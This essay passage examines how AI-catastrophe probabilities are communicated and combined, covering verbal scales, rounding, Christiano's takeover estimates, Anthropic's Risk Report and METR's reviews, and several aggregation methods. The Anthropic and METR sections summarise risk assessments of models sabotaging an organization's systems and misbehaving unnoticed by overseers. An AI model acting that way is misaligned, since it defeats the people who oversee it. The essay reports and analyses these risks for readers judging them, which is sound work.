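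Readers also react differently to different forms of the same number. According to Schneider and colleagues, people generally see a "5%" risk as smaller than a "1 in 20" risk, and "1 in 20" as smaller than "10 in 200", where the larger first number seems to make the risk feel bigger. A similar change of format had an enormous effect when members of the public gave their own estimates of extinction, but here readers receive a figure that somebody else chose.

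"1 in X" can also mislead people who are comparing risks. Some readers think that 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500, because 700 is the bigger number. Schneider and colleagues therefore recommend using the same second number for every risk being compared. In the 2022 tournament, the median probabilities of extinction by AI were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Readers can more easily see that the experts' figure is about eight times as high when the two are written as "about 4 in 1,000" and "30 in 1,000" than as "1 in 263" and "1 in 33".

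If a medical treatment has a side effect in "5 in 100" patients, readers can usefully picture 100 patients, five of whom have it. For AI risk to humanity, there is only one humanity, so "10 in 100" has to mean something like ten out of 100 imagined futures, and readers could wrongly think that someone has counted cases. Giving both forms, as in "10%, or 1 in 10", at least stops a writer from choosing whichever sounds more or less alarming.

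### What rounding costs

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Jeffrey Friedman, Philip Tetlock and three colleagues took 888,328 forecasts of world events and replaced the numbers with coarser ones that matched common verbal scales, including the terms US intelligence analysts use. The forecasts consistently became less accurate, and the loss didn't depend on extreme probabilities, short-run questions or one particular scoring rule. This is evidence against an argument often made by people who prefer words, that "likely" loses nothing because experts can't really distinguish a 60% chance from a 65% one.

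The Brier score shows roughly how much a good forecaster loses. If the right probability is *p* and she reports *q*, her expected score gets worse by (*p* − *q*)². If her forecasts are spread evenly over a band of width *w*, and she always reports the middle of the band, the average loss is

$$\frac{w^2}{12}$$

"Unlikely" in the American directive covers 20–45%, so the width *w* is 0.25 and the loss is about 0.005. Rounding to the nearest 5% reduces *w* to 0.05 and the loss to about 0.0002, which is 25 times smaller.

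Misreading can reduce accuracy far more than either. Collins and Mandel intended "unlikely" to mean 25%, but participants took it to mean 48% on average. Someone who forecast 48% when 25% was right would score about 0.054 worse, roughly ten times the loss from the rounding.

The opposite worry is that exact numbers suggest knowledge nobody has. Collins and Mandel cite research in which people took precision as a sign of expertise, and Shendruk feared readers would do the same with Hubinger's 10%. But a researcher can avoid false precision by rounding the number instead of replacing it with words. Changing "11.3%" to "about 10%" removes the misleading decimal and loses almost no accuracy, whereas "very unlikely" tells readers only that the probability is between 5% and 20%, and only if they know the scale.

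Rounding to the nearest 5% doesn't work for very small risks, because it turns 0.4% into zero. The Brier score also barely penalizes errors in this range, even when they matter for decisions. Reporting 3% when 0.1% is right overstates the risk thirtyfold but worsens the expected score by less than 0.001. A government that would pay up to $1 billion to remove the smaller risk should be willing to pay up to $30 billion to remove the larger one. Rounding to one significant figure (0.1%, 0.4%, 3%) works better for such risks.

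None of this shows that AI researchers' estimates are precise enough to justify even one significant figure. Friedman's team could measure the value of precision because they could check their forecasters' predictions against what happened. If a researcher's 10% might as easily have been 2% or 30%, most of the detail in the number is useless to readers, though they can still learn from it what the researcher thinks.

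### One probability on three scales

Readers who learn one official scale may still run into another. This table shows the terms that American intelligence reports, IPCC reports and NATO intelligence use for the same probabilities. The IPCC's ranges overlap, so the table gives its narrowest main or optional term that fits.

| Probability | US Directive 203 | IPCC | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | no term | exceptionally unlikely | highly unlikely |
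| 15% | very unlikely | unlikely | unlikely |
| 40% | unlikely | about as likely as not | unlikely or even chance |
| 62% | likely | about as likely as not | likely |
| 85% | very likely | likely | likely |
| 97% | almost certain | extremely likely | highly likely |

A 40% chance could appear as "unlikely" in an American estimate and as "about as likely as not" in a climate report. Even specialists mix up the terms. Schneider and colleagues give "almost certain" as the IPCC's term for 99–100%, but the IPCC's term is "virtually certain". American analysts use "almost certain" for 95–99%.

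### Christiano's "high risk"

In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave three public lectures in Toronto. He opened with what he called his most important sentence, that there is a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", as Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*. He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals are in charge as humans are today, and neither an ordinary person nor the US president could stop them. He specified the event and the period, but described the probability only as "high".

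None of the three scales includes "high risk," and people judge a risk partly by how bad the outcome would be. A 10% chance is a low risk if the outcome is rain on a picnic, but a very high one if it is a plane crash. Listeners could therefore agree with Christiano that the risk was high while imagining anything from 2% to 80%.

Paul Christiano soon gave numbers. In an interview published on November 16 (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he said the danger looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". The title of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, is a little more exact than his statement. He said only which of two orders of magnitude was closer. The halfway point between 1% and 10% is about 3% when measured by ratios, so his statement could fit a private estimate of 4% or 20%.

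If the risk were 10% in each of three years, the total would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. On the American scale, 27% is "unlikely", so an intelligence analyst who agreed with that figure would seem to contradict Christiano's "high risk". EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) gives a higher three-year figure, but only if AI companies take no proactive steps.

Christiano's numbers also let listeners examine his reasoning in a way that "high risk" would not. He told Patel that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow, and that the risk of takeover would be "significantly more than" 10% if developers rushed ahead without precautions. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, he must think that superintelligence built in those conditions would have a more than 30% chance of taking over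 (10% divided by one third).

*AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he also told his audience that for most of them, "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident". This compares AI accidents with other causes of death, and it can be true even if each person will probably die of something else. Suppose someone has a 30% chance of dying in an AI accident, 25% of dying from heart disease, 25% from cancer and 20% from everything else. AI is then the most likely cause, but there is a 70% chance that something else will kill them. Wells' subtitle, "AI will probably kill most of us", goes further than either of these statements.

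### Anthropic's "low"

Anthropic's assessment of its models sounds like the opposite of Christiano's. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models it had on July 15. One danger it considers is that a model with a lot of access inside an organization might tamper with the organization's systems or decisions in ways that make serious harm more likely later. The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" in its previous report to "low". Readers can see that the risk went up, but not whether it rose by half or tenfold.

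The "low" describes expected harm rather than a probability. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's guide to the assessment, explains that Anthropic defines the risk as the amount of catastrophic harm multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of a million deaths and a 1-in-800,000 chance that all eight billion people die both give an expected 10,000 deaths. Someone could give both the same rating, although a government might prepare for them very differently.

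Anthropic builds its rating from smaller judgments, which are also in words. It offers four lines of evidence about whether its models have a severe, hidden and pervasive form of misalignment. Two lead it to call this "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely", and its overall conclusion is "very unlikely". To see how that could work, suppose that "unlikely" means 25% (odds of 1 to 3) and "somewhat unlikely" means 40% (2 to 3). Starting from even odds, four independent pieces of evidence of that strength would give

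$$\frac{1}{3} \times \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{1}{3} = \frac{4}{81}$$

or a probability of about 5%, which is indeed "very unlikely" by most people's standards. But the reader's guide notes that many of Anthropic's arguments rely on the same assumption, that its models probably can't misbehave without being noticed. If that is wrong, several lines of evidence fail together, and the answer could be much higher than 5%. With numbers, a critic could recalculate the total under a different assumption. With words, she can only say that she finds "very unlikely" too confident.

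METR, the group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication, but required no redactions.

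An intelligence analyst would report METR's two judgments separately, as a low risk and low confidence in the evidence for it. Mowshowitz (2026) kept both in his heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". A shorter headline would probably have kept only the judgment that the risk is low. METR's reason for agreeing also matters, because limited abilities stop being reassuring as models improve.

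In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed with a "low" rating, this time for the dangers of AI that speeds up AI research. But it added that the July models might plausibly already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for that danger.

Anthropic's "low" and Christiano's "high" are compatible because Anthropic was rating particular models that existed in July 2026, while Christiano was talking about whatever companies build over the next three years. Hubinger made the same distinction in September when he called the risk from present models low but put the risk for the decade above 10%. A reader who sees only "low" and "high" is unlikely to realize that one person could believe both.

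Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies don't make standardized claims about risk that other people can clearly verify or falsify. For example, if one of the July models had caused a disaster, Anthropic could have defended the word "low" by replying that a low risk isn't zero. It could have given the same reply if it had reported a number, but outsiders could have scored the number along with the company's other forecasts.

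## What does a single probability hide, and can another measure show it?

Even if Anthropic had reported its risk as a number, outsiders wouldn't have known how much evidence was behind it. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, describes someone who has tossed a biased coin thousands of times and seen 83% of the tosses land heads. She should clearly put the chance of heads on the next toss close to 83%. He also describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. A passer-by could give an 83% chance that the next object is toothpaste, but would have almost no evidence for that number.

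The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) distinguishes how much evidence there is from how strongly it favors one side. One researcher might say 50% because she has read nothing, and another because he has read 200 papers that are evenly split. A few hours of reading could change her estimate much more than his. A single number for a group also hides how much its members disagree.

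### Five people, three averages

Suppose five researchers put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 70%. Their mean is about 19% and their median is 5%. A third option is the *geometric mean of odds*. To get it, convert each probability to odds, multiply the five odds together, take the fifth root, and convert the result back to a probability. Here it gives about 5%, like the median, but it reacts differently when one person changes their answer:

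| | Original answers | Lowest falls to one in a million | Highest rises to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 19.2% | 19.2% | 25.0% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.8% | 1.2% | 9.6% |

If the most optimistic of five people lowers their estimate from one in a thousand to one in a million, the arithmetic mean barely changes, but the geometric mean falls by about three quarters.

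The right choice depends on why the five disagree. If exactly one of them understands the problem and we don't know which, each answer has a one-in-five chance of being right, and we should use the mean. If all five have seen the same evidence and read it differently, there is a good case for the geometric mean, because it handles new evidence consistently. Suppose a new result triples everyone's odds. Taking the mean of the five old answers and then tripling its odds gives 42%, while tripling each researcher's odds first and then taking the mean gives 29%. The geometric mean gives 13% in either order.

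If the five have separate evidence, none of these averages is right, because independent findings that point the same way should together shift our estimate more than any one of them would alone. In all three cases, it is safer to publish the five answers than any average of them.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

A calculated probability also hides the chance that the calculation is flawed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make this point about reports that put the risk of some disaster extremely low. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the claim that the report's argument is sound. The report gives only the probability of *X* if *A* is true. The full probability is

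$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is. Then

$$P(X) = 10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 0.001 \times 0.001 \approx 10^{-6}$$

or one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of the risk now comes from the possibility of a mistake.

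If anything, one in a thousand is too low an estimate of the chance that the report is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received the scrutiny that those in top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Experts also make mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954, American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

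Correcting for the chance that an argument is unsound can change even a moderate probability substantially. Ord and colleagues think the correction hardly matters for such probabilities, since it might turn 10% into 10.001%, but this assumes the argument is very probably sound, which nobody can assume about AI. Suppose a reader gives Carlsmith's six-step calculation of 5% an even chance of being sound, and would put the risk at 20% if it isn't. Her total is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 20% = 12.5%.

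Correcting for the chance that an argument is unsound lowers very high estimates. If an argument implies a 99.99% risk, but has a 5% chance of being unsound, and the risk in that case is 20%, the overall risk is 96%. The probability falls by only about four percentage points, but the odds fall from 9,999 to 1 to about 24 to 1.

This formula is for calculations. A credence should already include a person's doubts about their own reasoning, just as the intelligence analyst's 64% included her doubts about the informant.

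A second argument helps if it doesn't depend on the first. Physicists examined whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. They gave three arguments that it would not, and all three would have to fail before there was any danger. The first was that such black holes would decay at once. If they were somehow stable, they would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, which would make them detectable in the effects of cosmic rays. If that argument failed too, the survival of very dense stars showed that any such black holes would grow too slowly to matter.

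### Belief and Plausibility

Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wants experts to report their ignorance separately. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, starts with a die. Someone has seen three of its six faces. One has a star, two are blank, and the other three could be anything. She can now answer three questions about the next roll:

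| Question | What she counts | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How strong is the evidence for a star? | The one star she has seen | 1/6, or 17% |
| How far could a star still be possible? | That star and the three unseen faces | 4/6, or 67% |
| How likely is a star? | One star among the three faces she has seen | 1/3, or 33% |

Lohn calls the first answer *Belief* and the second *Plausibility*. Both terms come from a theory that the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Belief here differs from Ramsey's degree of belief. Suppose a witness who is 80% reliable accuses a man of murder. The jury has 80% Belief in his guilt, but the other 20% isn't evidence that he is innocent, because an unreliable witness can still be right.

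For an AI catastrophe, an expert would divide 100% among certainty that it will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*) and ignorance (*I*), written [*C*, *N*, *I*]. Then

$$\text{Belief} = C, \qquad \text{Plausibility} = C + I, \qquad \text{probability} = \frac{C}{C+N}$$

Very different states of knowledge can lead to the same probability:

| [*C*, *N*, *I*] | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
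|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 25% | 0.1% | 99.7% |

The first expert knows everything relevant and thinks a catastrophe is fairly unlikely. The second knows almost nothing, and the little evidence she has favors safety by three to one. A government might want to act on the first estimate but respond to the second by paying for research.

Lohn also shows that people with very different probabilities could have the same Belief. In the adversarial collaboration, the skeptics started at 0.1% and the concerned group at 25%. Triplets of [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] would produce those probabilities. The groups would then agree about the evidence for a catastrophe but disagree about the evidence against it. Nobody asked the groups for their triplets, so this is only a possibility, and their written arguments suggest that they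 disagreed about both kinds of evidence.

The formula for the probability is the weakest part of the scheme. It leaves out the unseen faces, which is the same as assuming they resemble the ones already seen. Someone who had seen only one face, with a star on it, would get a probability of 100%. If the second expert in the table split her ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe, her probability would be about 50% instead of 25%. So the triplet describes her ignorance well, but it doesn't determine what she should bet.

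Plausibility could also mislead the public. A headline could report that the second expert finds a catastrophe "99.7% plausible", when by the same method she finds it 99.9% plausible that there will be no catastrophe. Both figures are high because she knows so little about which will happen.

### Combining experts who disagree

Lohn's method becomes more complicated with two experts. *Dempster's rule* multiplies their triplets together. Two experts support a catastrophe jointly when both are certain of it, or when one is certain and the other is ignorant. They conflict when one is certain of a catastrophe and the other is certain there won't be one. The rule throws the conflicting part away and scales up the rest:

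$$K = C_1N_2 + N_1C_2, \qquad C = \frac{C_1C_2 + C_1I_2 + I_1C_2}{1-K}$$

*Yager's rule* does the same multiplication but adds the conflict *K* to ignorance instead of discarding it.

Lohn works through two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. The result depends mostly on what they mean by the other 85% and 80%:

| What the experts mean by the rest | Rule | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
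|---|---|---|---|
| They don't know | Either | 32% | 100% |
| They are certain there will be no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| They are certain there will be no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| The same, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| The same, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

Dempster's rule combines expert estimates of 15% and 20% into 4.2%. It starts from even odds and treats each estimate as a separate piece of evidence. Since both are below 50%, both count as evidence against a catastrophe, and multiplying their odds gives 15/85 × 20/80, or about 1 to 23. This makes sense only if the two experts have independent evidence, and AI researchers mostly read the same papers. For experts who share evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which for ordinary probabilities and equal weights is the same as taking the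 geometric mean of odds.

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh found a more serious problem with Dempster's rule. In his example, one doctor is 99% certain that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumor 1%. A second doctor is 99% certain of a concussion and also gives a tumor 1%. Each has ruled out the other's main diagnosis, so a tumor is the only diagnosis both consider possible. The rule multiplies the two tumor figures (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001), discards the conflicting combinations, and scales the result up to 100%. It therefore makes a tumor certain, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

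The same could happen with AI if one expert gave 99% to a good future and 1% to a permanent dictatorship, while another gave 99% to extinction and 1% to a dictatorship. Dempster's rule would make the dictatorship certain. Yager's rule would give it a Belief of 0.01% and assign the other 99.99% to ignorance, which is a much better description of what a listener has learned.

Defenders of Dempster's rule can reply that its answer follows from what the doctors said. If meningitis and concussion are impossible, only a tumor remains, and ordinary probability theory would give the same answer. The mistake, on this view, was to treat both doctors as infallible. If we consider each doctor 90% reliable and assign the other 10% to ignorance, the combined Belief in a tumor drops from 100% to about 1%, and meningitis and concussion get about 47% each. But a method whose answer can change that much when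 we admit a little doubt must be used carefully, and Lohn accepts that its "strange and varied outcomes" are an important shortcoming.

He also accepts that experts may be worse at estimating Belief than probability, because they have had less practice. His most useful proposal, which needs none of this arithmetic, is to ask an expert for a probability, then how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and then how strong the evidence is that it won't.

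### Ranges of credence

Another way to show ignorance is to give a range. The philosopher James Joyce, whom Elga quotes, argued in 2005 that we should not assign a precise probability at all when evidence is incomplete or ambiguous. On this view, even a perfect reasoner who looked into the stranger's bag of toothpaste and jellyfish should have a spread of credences, perhaps from 10% to 80%, rather than a single figure such as 54%.

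The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such a state of mind to a committee. Each member has a precise probability that the evidence doesn't rule out, and every member updates on new evidence. Suppose a researcher's committee ranges from 1% to 30% on an AI catastrophe, and a new result triples each member's odds. The range is now 3% to 56%, which is wider in percentage points even though she knows more.

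Ranges can also explain some choices that a single probability can't. Suppose an urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but they would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that red is more likely than blue, and the second implies the opposite. With a range, the chance of blue is anything from zero to two thirds, and these people may prefer bets whose chances they know.

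Elga argues that perfectly rational people can't have such ranges, because nobody can explain how they should act on them. He imagines a woman whose probability of rain tomorrow is 10–80%. She cares only about money, and knows that she will be offered two bets, one right after the other:

- Bet A: she loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B: she wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

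Someone who takes both bets is certain to gain $5. With any single probability *p*, Bet A is worth 15 − 25*p* dollars on average and Bet B is worth 25*p* − 10. Bet A's value is positive when *p* is below 60% and Bet B's is positive when *p* is above 40%, so a person with a precise probability always accepts at least one. But across the woman's range, Bet A is worth anything from −$5 to $12.50, and Bet B anything from −$7.50 to $10. If she may refuse any bet that looks bad to part of her committee, she may refuse both and give up a certain $5.

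She could avoid this by betting as if her probability were the midpoint, 45%. But then her range wouldn't affect what she does, and evidence too vague to justify a precise probability would have to justify a precise price. She could also plan to accept Bet B if she refuses Bet A. Elga objects that Bet B offers her the same money whether or not she refused Bet A, so the earlier refusal shouldn't matter.

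Several philosophers have replied. Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that someone with a range can still make reasonable sequences of decisions. Elga has since accepted, in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, that his argument doesn't work against one rule. Under that rule, the woman chooses whatever has the best worst-case average across her range, taking her later choices into account. She can foresee that if she refuses Bet A, she will also refuse Bet B, because its worst-case average is −$7.50, and she will end up with nothing. If she accepts Bet A, she will accept Bet B too, because together they guarantee $5, so she accepts both.

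Defenders of ranges can use this rule to answer Elga, but someone who follows it will sometimes pay to avoid learning relevant information.

No scoring rule rewards honest ranges the way the Brier score rewards honest probabilities, which is a more practical difficulty for a researcher who wants to publish an estimate. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, rely on a theorem that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for imprecise probabilities. A range of 0–100% can never be wrong, and we have no fully satisfactory way to penalize someone who gives it for everything.

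Readers may also not know what a range represents. When Dario Amodei gives 10–25%, he might mean that any credence in that range is reasonable given the evidence, that he can't tell exactly what he believes, or that his answer depends on what governments do.

### One number and how far it might move

Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, recommends giving a precise number instead of a vague phrase such as "fairly unlikely", and adding how *resilient* the number is, meaning how little it would be likely to change with further work. For example, a forecaster might put the chance of a famine in South Sudan this year at 12%, and add that she would expect another five hours on the question to move her estimate by about six percentage points.

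Suppose Dana and Eli both put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%. Dana has studied the question for years, and expects that another year of research would move her estimate to 9% or 11%, with equal probability. Eli thinks the risk depends almost entirely on whether one approach to alignment works, and he expects a year of research to settle that. He sees a two-thirds chance that the approach will prove to work, which would lower his estimate to 1%, and a one-third chance that it won't, which would raise it to 28%. His average is 2/3 × 1% + 1/3 × 28% = 10%, the same as Dana's.

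The average of a forecaster's possible future estimates has to equal her present estimate, as it did for the skeptics and their cruxes. It is easy to overlook this when describing resilience. In one of Lewis's examples, a forecaster expects an hour's thought to move her "up or down by a factor of 2". From 10%, that means 20% or 5%. If she thought the two equally likely, her average would be 12.5%, so to keep it at 10% she must think halving is twice as likely as doubling.

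Resilience resembles the analytic confidence of intelligence reports, but a reader can't tell from "low confidence" whether the estimate might move by two points or twenty. A reader can also check a statement of resilience long before anyone knows whether AI causes a catastrophe. If Dana's estimate is 30% a year from now, she probably misjudged how settled her opinion was. One surprise proves little, but someone who keeps records on many questions could learn whether their estimates usually move further than they expect.

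A statement about an estimate's resilience must name the new evidence it considers, because an estimate may change little after another week of reading but a lot if an AI company releases a surprising model. A forecaster may also fail to imagine the discovery that would change her mind, and so overstate her estimate's resilience.

### Does the spread change a decision?

Eli could describe his state of mind as a distribution over probabilities, with a two-thirds chance that the risk is 1% and a one-third chance that it is 28%. Alex Bates, a health economist, argued in the 2022 essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that such distributions matter at least as much as the central estimate.

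Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each of six steps to a catastrophe, adapted from Carlsmith's. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%. He then picked one answer at random for each step, usually from different people, multiplied the six together, and repeated this 5,000 times. The risk was below 3% in about half of these simulations and 50% or more in about one in twenty. His best estimate was the geometric mean of odds, 1.6%.

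Most results were low because the answers are multiplied together, so one low answer makes the whole product low and a high answer can't offset it. If four steps are at 60% and one is at 10%, the product is 1.3% even when the sixth step is certain.

Mixing different people's answers causes part of the effect. Suppose one person gives every step 50%, for a total of 1.6%, and another gives every step 90%, for a total of 53%. The mean of their totals is 27%. If we choose each step's answer at random from either person, the average total is only 12%, because most of the resulting combinations include both 50% and 90% answers. But people who are pessimistic about one step are often pessimistic about the next. When Bates kept each respondent's answers together, the mean rose from about 10% to 17%, and the geometric mean from 1.6% to 2.3%.

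Readers of the essay also objected to the geometric mean. Bates described his simulations as worlds that we might be living in. Suppose a coin toss decides whether our world has a 1% risk or a 39% risk. Among 1,000 such worlds, about 500 have the lower risk, and five of those end in catastrophe, while 195 of the other 500 do. That makes 200 catastrophes, so for someone who doesn't know which world they are in, the probability of catastrophe is 20%, the mean of the two risks. The geometric mean of odds gives about 7%, and anyone who used it to set the price of a bet would lose money, though it can be a sensible way to combine several people's opinions.

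So for a decision that can't wait, only the mean matters. If we count only money, a $2 trillion measure that would halve the risk of a $100 trillion catastrophe is worthwhile if the risk is above 4%. Dana and Eli both put the risk at 10%, so on either estimate the measure has an expected net gain of $3 trillion.

If the government can wait a year for better research, Dana's and Eli's estimates lead to different advice. Under Dana's estimate, the risk will turn out to be 9% or 11%, and the government will spend the money either way, so it gains nothing by waiting. Under Eli's, there is a two-thirds chance that the risk will turn out to be 1%, in which case the government can keep its $2 trillion, and a one-third chance that it will be 28%, in which case the measure brings a net gain of $12 trillion. The average gain is $4 trillion, which is $1 trillion more than the government would gain on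 average by acting now. The research would therefore be worth up to $1 trillion, as long as the catastrophe doesn't happen during the year and the measure still works afterwards.

This supports Bates's advice that funders should spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low. But Eli can name the result that would move him to 1% or 28%, whereas the spread in Bates's simulations comes from disagreement among 42 people, some of which may be about things that no research will settle in time. Before a government delays a decision because there is an even chance that the risk is below 3%, it should ask what finding could show that the risk is that low.
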